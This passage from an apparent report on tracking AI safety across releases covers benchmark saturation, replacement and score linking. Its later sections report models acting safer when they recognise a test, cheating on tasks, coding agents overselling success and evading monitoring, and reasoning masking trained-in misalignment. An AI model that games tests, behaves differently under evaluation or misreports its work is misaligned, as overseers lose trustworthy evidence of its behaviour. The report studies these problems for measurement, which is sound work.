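Each of these studies compares releases without first checking how much scores on the whole test vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan (2026) starts with that check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

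The test has three parts. The first checks whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, and the second checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two parts has 30 questions in six wordings. The third has 35 harmful requests. Another model marks each reply, and the score is the percentage of acceptable replies.

Kaplan applied the test to two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. The method has four steps:

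- **Null test.** Each model version answers every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, which is what chance should produce.
- **Known doses.** Kaplan trained copies of each model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The test should detect a larger change as the share rises. The baseline is the copy trained only on correct answers, because any extra training can change a model.
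- **Noise accounting.** The marking model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it marked the same replies again. Its randomness caused 2% to 16% of the variation in the main comparisons on self-interest, while the tested models' own randomness caused 73% to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a steadier judge would.
- **Bounds on "no change".** When the test finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still be hidden. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval.

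Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change a test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Wang's figures use a less strict threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and a real change of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

On the self-interest questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Detecting a 5-point change in those noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was much larger, at 11 to 23 points. Comparing rates of rare failures takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

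Kaplan also argues that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the model it grades, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. The null test can't confirm that the biases stay the same, because both sets of replies come from the same model and the judge never sees a new style. A second judge from another model family found broadly the same changes, which is better evidence that the large ones are real.

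### How reasoning hid a change

Kaplan's most surprising result came from turning Qwen's reasoning off. The table shows how much the self-interest score changed, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

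With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost the same as the baseline, with any change in score bounded at 3 points either way. With reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, scored 19 points lower after training on the same share of harmful answers.

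A little reasoning hid most of the change. In another run, the drop at the 75% dose was 21 points without reasoning but only 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. The model rarely followed misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer, so it did not seem to be using the reasoning to hide bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning.

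The score with reasoning on accurately describes how the model behaves in that setting, which may be the one most users get. But it would mislead a company that switches reasoning off to save money. Developers who offer both settings should test each release with both.

How Kaplan handled unfinished answers may also have hidden some of the change. With reasoning on, the trained copies often used up their 8,000 tokens before answering, which the original model almost never did. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, up to three times. When a later experiment cut the reasoning off and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% dose.

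Scores can also depend on which server runs the model. The original Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the main comparisons with reasoning on used different servers for different copies. The 3-point bound doesn't include this variation, so the true uncertainty is larger. The comparisons with reasoning off avoided this problem, and the variation between servers is far too small to explain a 30-point drop.

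Both models are small and open, and Kaplan deliberately caused the changes with harmful medical and financial advice. Most doses had only one training run. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would detect changes between a company's commercial releases, or whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. Outside evaluators usually can't create known doses for a closed model, because they can't freely train copies of it. They can still run the null test, pair the results by prompt and publish a bound whenever they find no change.

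## What happens to the record when the test is replaced?

Comparing two releases prompt by prompt works only while the developer keeps using the same prompts. Most safety tests eventually need replacing, and scores from the new test aren't directly comparable with scores from the old one.

### Why do safety tests wear out?

A test is saturated when models score so close to one end of its scale that it can hardly distinguish them. If a new release of a chatbot halves the failure rate from 12% to 6%, the developer needs about 350 prompts per release for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, but about 4,700 if the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Pairing the results would reduce both numbers. The same problem arises at the other end of the scale, when almost every attack succeeds on every model.

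Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Stewart and colleagues found that by October 2026, most of the refusal benchmarks on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which dates from November 2024, did little to separate models.

Contamination means that test prompts have entered a model's training data, which can happen by accident. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, prompts recorded during an online test can easily end up in later training data. The chatbot in the fraud test might then fail on 2% of the 200 prompts but still fail on 12% of new ones.

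Hazards also change, and a test for chatbots that only write text has no tasks in which an agent sends money to a scammer. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may withdraw it, just as providers retire the models under test. The replacement will make different mistakes, so the score can change even if the prompts stay the same.

A developer that keeps the same test can compare scores over time, but the test covers less and less of the current risk. Replacing the test makes the new scores more relevant but leaves no earlier scores to compare them with.

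### OpenAI's harder prompts

OpenAI has replaced its standard test of whether models produce content that its policies forbid. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that recent models did very well on this test, and added a harder one. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said that the standard test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and that OpenAI would soon stop publishing the results. The replacement, called Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble real use and usually run over several turns. By GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI was using Production Benchmarks to report on forbidden content.

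Recent models scored almost perfectly on the standard test, but o4-mini scored 0.724 on threatening hate speech in Production Benchmarks, so about 28% of its responses were unsafe. Someone who compared scores from different system cards without noticing that the test had changed could easily think that OpenAI's models had become much less safe.

OpenAI reran o3 and GPT-4o on both the old and new tests, and the GPT-5 card reports their results alongside those of the two main GPT-5 models. The new test showed differences that a saturated one could hide. GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech. However, OpenAI tested the latest versions of the older models, so their scores may differ slightly from those at launch.

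The way OpenAI chose the new prompts could also favour newer models. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If an old and a new model each fail on 50 of 1,000 requests, with 30 failures in common, they are equally safe on the full set. But a test made of the old model's 50 failures would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 60%. The real effect is probably smaller, because models answer partly at random and the test may draw on several models' failures. The bias matters least when both models came out after OpenAI had collected the prompts. The card also has a separate section on representative prompts, which should avoid this bias.

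### AILuminate's moving grades

AILuminate's official test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of specialised models judges the responses. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how the percentage of violating responses becomes a grade. The top grade, Excellent, requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades depend on a ratio:

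ratio = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

A ratio of up to 0.5 is Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 to just under 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. A system can therefore lose its grade without changing, as in this invented example.

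| Reference violation rate | System's violation rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1.25 | Good |
| 3% | 5% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 1.5% | 5% | 3.33 | Poor |

The published English results suggest this could happen quickly. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B is the only accessible system graded Very Good, so under the published rules the second-best accessible system sets the reference, with a violation rate at least twice Gemma's. If one more small open model matched Gemma and MLCommons updated the reference, the reference rate would fall by at least half. Gemma would drop to Good, and the system that now sets the reference would drop from Good to Fair or Poor.

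A relative grade suits a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is competitive today, but it is a bad way to track safety over time. The percentages would be better for that, provided the prompts and the judge stayed the same.

Replacing the judge could also change a grade. MLCommons wants its judge to miss as few violations as possible, so the judge raises many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias affects the grades much less because it affects the reference too. But the bias only partly cancels out. Suppose that a system's true violation rate is 1% and the reference's is 4%, a ratio of 0.25. If the judge catches every violation but also flags 3% of harmless responses, it will score them at about 4.0% and 6.9%. The ratio rises to 0.58, and the system gets Good instead of Very Good. Switching to a judge without false alarms would raise the grade even though the system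 was no safer.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare official results only if they come from the same version of the benchmark in the same language. In MLCommons' results, Gemma 2 9B is graded Very Good in English and Good in French, while Mistral Large with output moderation is graded Good in English and Very Good in French. The French test has its own prompts and possibly a different reference, so these grades don't show that Gemma is less safe in French.

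When a version goes out of date, companies must declare that its results are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This stops them from advertising old grades, but the main policies in Ghosh and colleagues' paper don't require anyone to rerun old systems on the new version. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, so there was no newer version to rerun them on.

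### How METR replaced its tasks

A better-documented replacement comes from a test of ability. METR (2026), a research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. Because the best models could already do most of the old tasks, METR also raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

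METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the rest because some were no longer available, a few very old ones would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The table shows seven of the re-estimated models, with their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
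|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those for the oldest models went down and those for newer models went up, so progress looks faster. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks, and is 89 times as long on the new ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means about 26% more doublings per year.

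METR also changed the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, METR ran three models in all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The results are again in minutes, and small differences from the table above arise because the estimates are separate.

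| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the software. The o3 results fit this explanation, because its horizon rose with the new tasks on either software. The GPT-4o results fit less well, because changing only the software lowered its horizon by about a third. The confidence intervals are wide, but on the old tasks both models also had significantly higher success rates with the old software than with the new.

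METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new horizon is a slightly different quantity. It considers the better test worth this change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old series available beside the new one and links to the raw data, so readers can see how much of a trend depends on the choice of tasks.

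### Converting old scores into new ones

When an old model is no longer available, evaluators can try to estimate its score on the new test by linking, which uses results from models that have been run on both tests. The following example uses three invented models and their failure rates.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% |
| B | 8% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 24% |

Start with models A and B. Between them, the old score rises by 4 points and the new score by 10, so each point on the old test corresponds to 10 / 4 = 2.5 points on the new one. Model A's score of 4% on the old test accounts for 2.5 × 4 = 10 of its 20 points on the new test. The other 10 are a constant, which gives

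new score = 10 + 2.5 × old score

The formula also converts new scores to old ones. A model that scores 25% on the new test should score (25 − 10) / 2.5 = 6% on the old one.

A straight line always fits two models' scores perfectly, so checking whether the link is accurate takes a third model. Model C scores 2% on the old test, so it should score 10 + 2.5 × 2 = 15% on the new one, but it scores 24%. A tester who had only the new score would convert it to 5.6% on the old test, nearly three times the true figure.

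Fitting a curve wouldn't help either, because Model C is safer than A on the old test but less safe on the new one. Any formula in which a higher old score means a higher new score will get at least one of them wrong. If these differences are real, the tests don't measure the same thing. Perhaps the old test consists of blunt requests, which C is good at refusing, and the new one consists of long conversations, in which C gives in easily.

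Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check whether the gap could be noise. With 200 independent prompts in each test, the standard error of the 9-point gap between C's actual and predicted scores is about 8 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 2,000 prompts in each, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and the link has almost certainly failed. The standard error is so large with 200 prompts because small errors in the old scores change the slope a lot. Testing more models would also reduce it, especially if their scores cover the whole range.

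For the same reason, testers need to link the new test to the old one before the old one saturates. OpenAI ran four models on both of its tests of forbidden content, but if all four models score about 99% on the old test, their scores hardly vary enough to estimate a slope.

### Why does linking suit capability scores better?

A straight line also gives impossible results near the ends of the scale. In the example above, a model that scores 5% on the new test would get −2% on the old one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids this with an S-shaped curve. In its usual form,

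expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises with ability. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and α is 1 for both. Models with abilities of 5 and 6 would score 99.3% and 99.8% on the easy test, which makes them look almost the same, but 73% and 88% on the hard one.

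According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. It can therefore compare models from periods so far apart that no single benchmark is useful for both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares this to ranking students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying statistical model, which places AI models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale.

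A single scale measures ability reasonably well because models that are good at one hard task tend to be good at others. METR's revision fits this pattern, since the seven models in the first table stayed in the same order even though the estimates changed by up to 57%.

Safety is less like a single ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three separate factors explained most of the differences between models. They call these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A developer can make a model refuse more without making it more truthful, so a link between a refusal test and a truthfulness test is likely to fail for some models.

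Linking two tests is more likely to work if they measure the same factor, but a shared label isn't enough. Results from Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks agreed much better for fraud than for privacy, so a developer could reasonably try to link two fraud tests, but two privacy tests might even rank two models in opposite orders of safety. The eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also use different kinds of judge, from a search for fixed phrases to a language model, so a link may fail because of differences in marking rather than in the models' behaviour.

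*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also describes how safety tests differ from capability tests. It reports that many safety scores are close to the maximum, and argues that whether one safety benchmark predicts another is a poorly defined question because they target different harms. That goes slightly too far, since the fraud results show that some benchmarks can agree, but testers do need to check each link between benchmarks separately.

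A new safety test often differs from the old one in kind as well as difficulty, whereas a harder mathematics test is usually closer to the one it replaces. For example, OpenAI replaced its standard test with one that uses far more multi-turn conversations, which may require a different kind of caution from the model.

### Which remedies are worth the cost?

The most reliable remedy is to run the old models on the new test instead of converting their old scores. The results can then be compared directly, even if the two tests measure different things. This takes planning, because developers may soon withdraw the old models. METR ran two models on its new tasks, using the old software, before the models' developer withdrew them.

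Running new models on the old test for a while also helps. If both tests show an improvement, the conclusion doesn't depend on the change of test. The cost can be small. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the cost of several benchmarks by 97% to 99% by estimating the full score from about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers. However, ten prompts are a risky basis for measuring rare failures, and the method relies on estimates of prompt difficulty that may not suit a new kind of model.

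Private prompts slow contamination. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the testing company Gray Swan publishes safety results, keeps its test items private for this reason and has a public changelog. The secrecy is imperfect, though, because anyone who tests a closed model through its API has to send the prompts to the company that runs it. Secrecy also makes the score harder to reproduce, since outsiders can't run the same test or check whether the prompts make sense.

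AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, which MLCommons balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. If a system does much better on the practice prompts, its developer may have trained on them. A test designer could prepare replacements in a similar way, by writing a very large set of prompts at the start, dividing it at random and releasing one part at a time. The parts would be about equally difficult, so their scores would be comparable without a link. This deals with contamination, but models would saturate all the parts at about the same time, and no part would cover a hazard that nobody had thought of when the prompts were written.

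When only the judge changes, rescoring archived responses with the new judge solves most of the problem. Suppose the old release scored 12% on the fraud test, and the same responses score 15% with the new judge. If the new release scores 11% with the new judge, the fair comparison is with 15%, not 12%. MLCommons keeps the responses from its tests and uses them to check its judges, so it could rescore them whenever it changes a judge.

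MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark will need something similar. According to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, version 0.5 uses the same judge for responses to ordinary prompts and to attacks, so the difference between the two scores doesn't come from a change of judge. The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.8 points under attack. Version 1.0 is due to have a more accurate judge and more kinds of attack. If the average score then falls by 25 points, MLCommons will have to re-mark the old responses with the new judge to know how much of the extra 5.2 points comes from the judge.

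Evaluators can also keep a few open-weight models as permanent references and test them alongside every new release. If a reference model's score on an unchanged test changes by more than its usual random variation, the judge or the software has probably changed. AILuminate's references are open models, so MLCommons could publish each system's ratio to the original references as well as to the current ones.

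Fixed references wouldn't make those ratios comparable between tests, even with a perfect link. In the linking example, model A fails half as often as model B on the old test (4% versus 8%) but two thirds as often on the new one (20% versus 30%). If B were the reference, A's grade would fall from Very Good to Good even though neither model had changed.

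## What if a model behaves differently because it is being tested?

The criteria for a good metric assume that measuring something doesn't change it. That assumption fails when an organisation sends its staff simulated phishing emails but announces the date beforehand. People will be more careful that day, so few will respond. A second announced test, or one by an outside firm, might give the same low response rate, but neither would show how staff behave on an ordinary day. The assumption may also fail for a language model, because the prompts and tasks in a test often look different from real ones.

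Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it or acting on it. If a model recognises a test but responds exactly as it would to a real user, its score is still accurate.

The score becomes misleading when the model responds differently because it recognises a test. Suppose two releases of the fraud chatbot behave identically, except that the new one recognises more of the prompts as a test.

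| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts recognised as a test | 30% | 70% |
| Failure rate on recognised prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate on unrecognised prompts | 15% | 15% |
| Overall score | 12% | 8% |

The new release meets the developer's 10% limit, but both releases would fail on 15% of similar requests from real users, as long as they didn't mistake those for a test. Repeating the test, even at another laboratory, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chatbot would recognise much the same prompts each time. An evaluator who wrote more realistic prompts might get a higher failure rate, so a failure to reproduce the score would be a useful warning.

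Training on similar tests can cause the same gap even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. A chatbot that has learned to refuse the usual wordings of a fraud request may refuse them from testers and scammers alike, but still comply when a scammer words the request differently. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in its coding training and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The evaluators needed a different kind of task to expose this, because more realistic chat prompts might not have done so.

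### How well do models recognise tests?

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. It summarised each model's answers as an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models did better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87.

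The researchers treat these figures as upper limits, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

The result also depends on which question the model is asked. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the records as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable for a benchmark built from real work. The choice of real-use records also matters. Every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between the models that wrote the records accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, enough to change which models seemed most aware. An awareness score therefore needs a fixed test setup as much as a safety score does.

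Another method is to count how often a model mentions testing without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on three Claude models, and Anthropic published the results in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions testing without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
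| Labels a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising the tests, although counting only the mentions would suggest that awareness had almost disappeared. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look there for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and signs of awareness in the responses was never above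 0.19. The rarity of these signs limits how high the correlation can be. If they appear in only 5% of a model's responses, even an internal signal that perfectly separates those responses from the rest gives a correlation of just under 0.4. However, for four of the six models the correlation was no higher than for a random internal signal, so the link seems weak.

The most recent figures come closer to measuring whether models act on their awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator model examines the internal activity behind each conversation, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that the judge found such a connection in 43% of the audit conversations for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,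 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is fair, because a reader can't tell from the 43% whether the safety scores are too good, too bad or about right.

Developers may find it hard to train this awareness away. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a small training run in which awareness increased even though the researchers had removed every example that showed it.

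### The evaluator that gave no verdict

Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. The summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card concludes that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

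Apollo was probably right not to turn these results into a score. A run of tests without failures normally gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but here the limit would have applied only to situations that the model recognised as tests. Validity also conflicted with timeliness, one of Jansen's requirements for a metric, because a valid test would have taken Apollo too long to build.

The UK institute, by contrast, tested an early version of the same model for three working days, found no sabotage of safety research, and published that result with a warning that the model's awareness of being tested might have affected it. Apollo called the level of stated awareness high, while the UK institute found it in 2.3% of interactions, so the model's tendency to mention testing evidently depends on the test.

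Anthropic declined to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results for a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because the model often stated that it was in a test, according to a passage from its system card quoted by Willison (2025). METR had similar doubts about Opus 4.6. In its review, it rated its agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

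### Does awareness change the score?

Some experiments directly change a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 by suppressing an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. According to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Suppressing other signals, including random ones, had much smaller effects. With the signal suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the ordinary Opus 4.5 but less than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. A fair comparison of the two Opus models would suppress the signal in both, so this result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is less safe than Opus 4.5.

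*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports a simpler experiment. It measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task that tempts an agent to take a shortcut, with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
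| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one, and with it the gap was 46 points. If the only test had been one that both models recognised, the improvement would have looked twice as large. The post covers a single task and calls its results very tentative, but this kind of error makes scores from successive releases hard to compare.

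Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

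The two results may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at its purpose. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) points out that awareness could raise a failure rate in another way, since a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if they seem to have no real consequences. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer, so they can't correct every score in the same direction.

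There is also good evidence that awareness of being tested sometimes matters little. According to Kaplan, *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Kaplan's own test of whether training had changed a model's behaviour also suggests this. Two judge models gave its questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But among the 30 questions about self-interest, the model's behaviour changed just as much on the more test-like ones as on the others.

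But with only 30 questions, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.36 to 0.36. Most of the questions also looked like tests, so Kaplan couldn't compare them with questions that looked real.

Kaplan also found a case in which the model mentioned testing much more often but its score barely changed. When the prompt contained 100 examples of correct medical advice, the model mentioned testing in its reasoning on 39% of the questions. When the examples were harmful, it did so on 75%, but its self-interest score moved by less than one point. The mentions may have had no effect, or the harmful examples might have worsened the score if the model had not recognised the test. The score was also already close to perfect, so awareness of the test could hardly have improved it.

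There is strong evidence that mentioning a test is different from acting on it, but weaker evidence on how much test awareness affects scores in general. The effect varies between models and can appear in a new release, as seems to have happened between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Finding that awareness didn't affect one model's scores therefore gives little reassurance about its successor.

### When the score becomes the target

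Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a hospital rewards short waiting times, staff may shorten the recorded times by having patients wait in ambulances outside. The same can happen with a safety test even if the model doesn't know it is being tested, because a developer that selects the version with the best score will also tend to select versions that benefit from weaknesses in the test.

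The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning cites UC Berkeley researchers who got near-perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks without completing any tasks. Those scores could be perfectly repeatable, and any laboratory that reused the same exploit and scoring code should be able to reproduce them. The benchmarks measure capability, but developers have strong reasons to want good safety scores too.

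Developers partly recognise the problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It also acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. The best protection is probably to keep some tests out of training and model selection and use them only for a final check. If a release improves a lot on the tests that guided its development but not on the held-back tests, the higher score probably overstates how much safer the model has become.

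### Would more realistic tests help?

If a model can't tell a test from real use, it can't behave differently in the test. Some evaluators think they can already build such tests. Ivanov built LURE, a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't want), and reports that models couldn't distinguish them from real use. Ivanov argues that it isn't a problem if models sometimes suspect a test during real use, as long as they can't tell the two apart.

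Evaluators have to measure realism again for each release, because a new model may detect a test that earlier models did not. Making the test more realistic also changes it, so evaluators can compare old and new results only if they rerun the old models on the new version or link the two sets of scores. Some situations are also hard to make realistic. A developer can easily imitate an ordinary request for a sales letter, but an opportunity to blackmail an executive tends to look staged.

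*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) instead proposes that developers remove details of specific tests from the data they train models on. Unlike keeping the tests secret, this would let outsiders keep running and checking them. The argument for this approach is still mostly conceptual, and the approach would not help with tasks that look artificial even to a model that has never read about them.

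### Data from real use

Developers can avoid much of the problem by reusing real conversations. Williams and colleagues designed their simulation of ChatGPT's deployment partly for this reason. In an online discussion of the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, one participant says that models show less awareness of being tested in the simulation than in real use, as long as the simulation doesn't include simulated tools. The likely reason is that real tools produce errors and other surprises that make a model suspect it is being tested.

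A reused conversation differs from real use because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages and found that the model that wrote the original replies still affected how test-like the conversation looked. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, which a developer can usually do with its own products.

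Anthropic used a similar approach to look for sabotage. It reran 9,000 randomly chosen coding requests from its own staff with Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged no cases. If the requests were independent, then with 95% confidence, this check would flag sabotage in fewer than about 1 in 3,000 such requests. This limit applies to ordinary work at Anthropic, where few requests would give a model much reason or opportunity for sabotage.

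Evaluators can also measure misbehaviour directly in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in about 2%. Such figures are available only after release, so they can't inform the decision to release that model, but they can show whether the earlier tests were accurate. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work. Outsiders can rarely get more data than this because, as OpenAI notes, user conversations are private and companies usually can't share them.

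### Reading a model's internal state

A model's internal signals can reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so, and evaluators can suppress those signals to estimate how much the awareness affects its behavior. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025) that checked this approach on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

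It is harder to know whether a signal means the same thing in a commercial model, whose behaviour outside the test is unknown. In a related case, Kaplan reports that training a model on correct medical advice moved its internal signal for power-seeking about twice as far as then adding harmful content did, although the correct advice hadn't made the model's behaviour worse. A signal named after a trait can therefore respond to other things too. Evaluators outside the company usually can't use this method because they can't access the internal activity of closed models.

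### Reporting awareness beside the score

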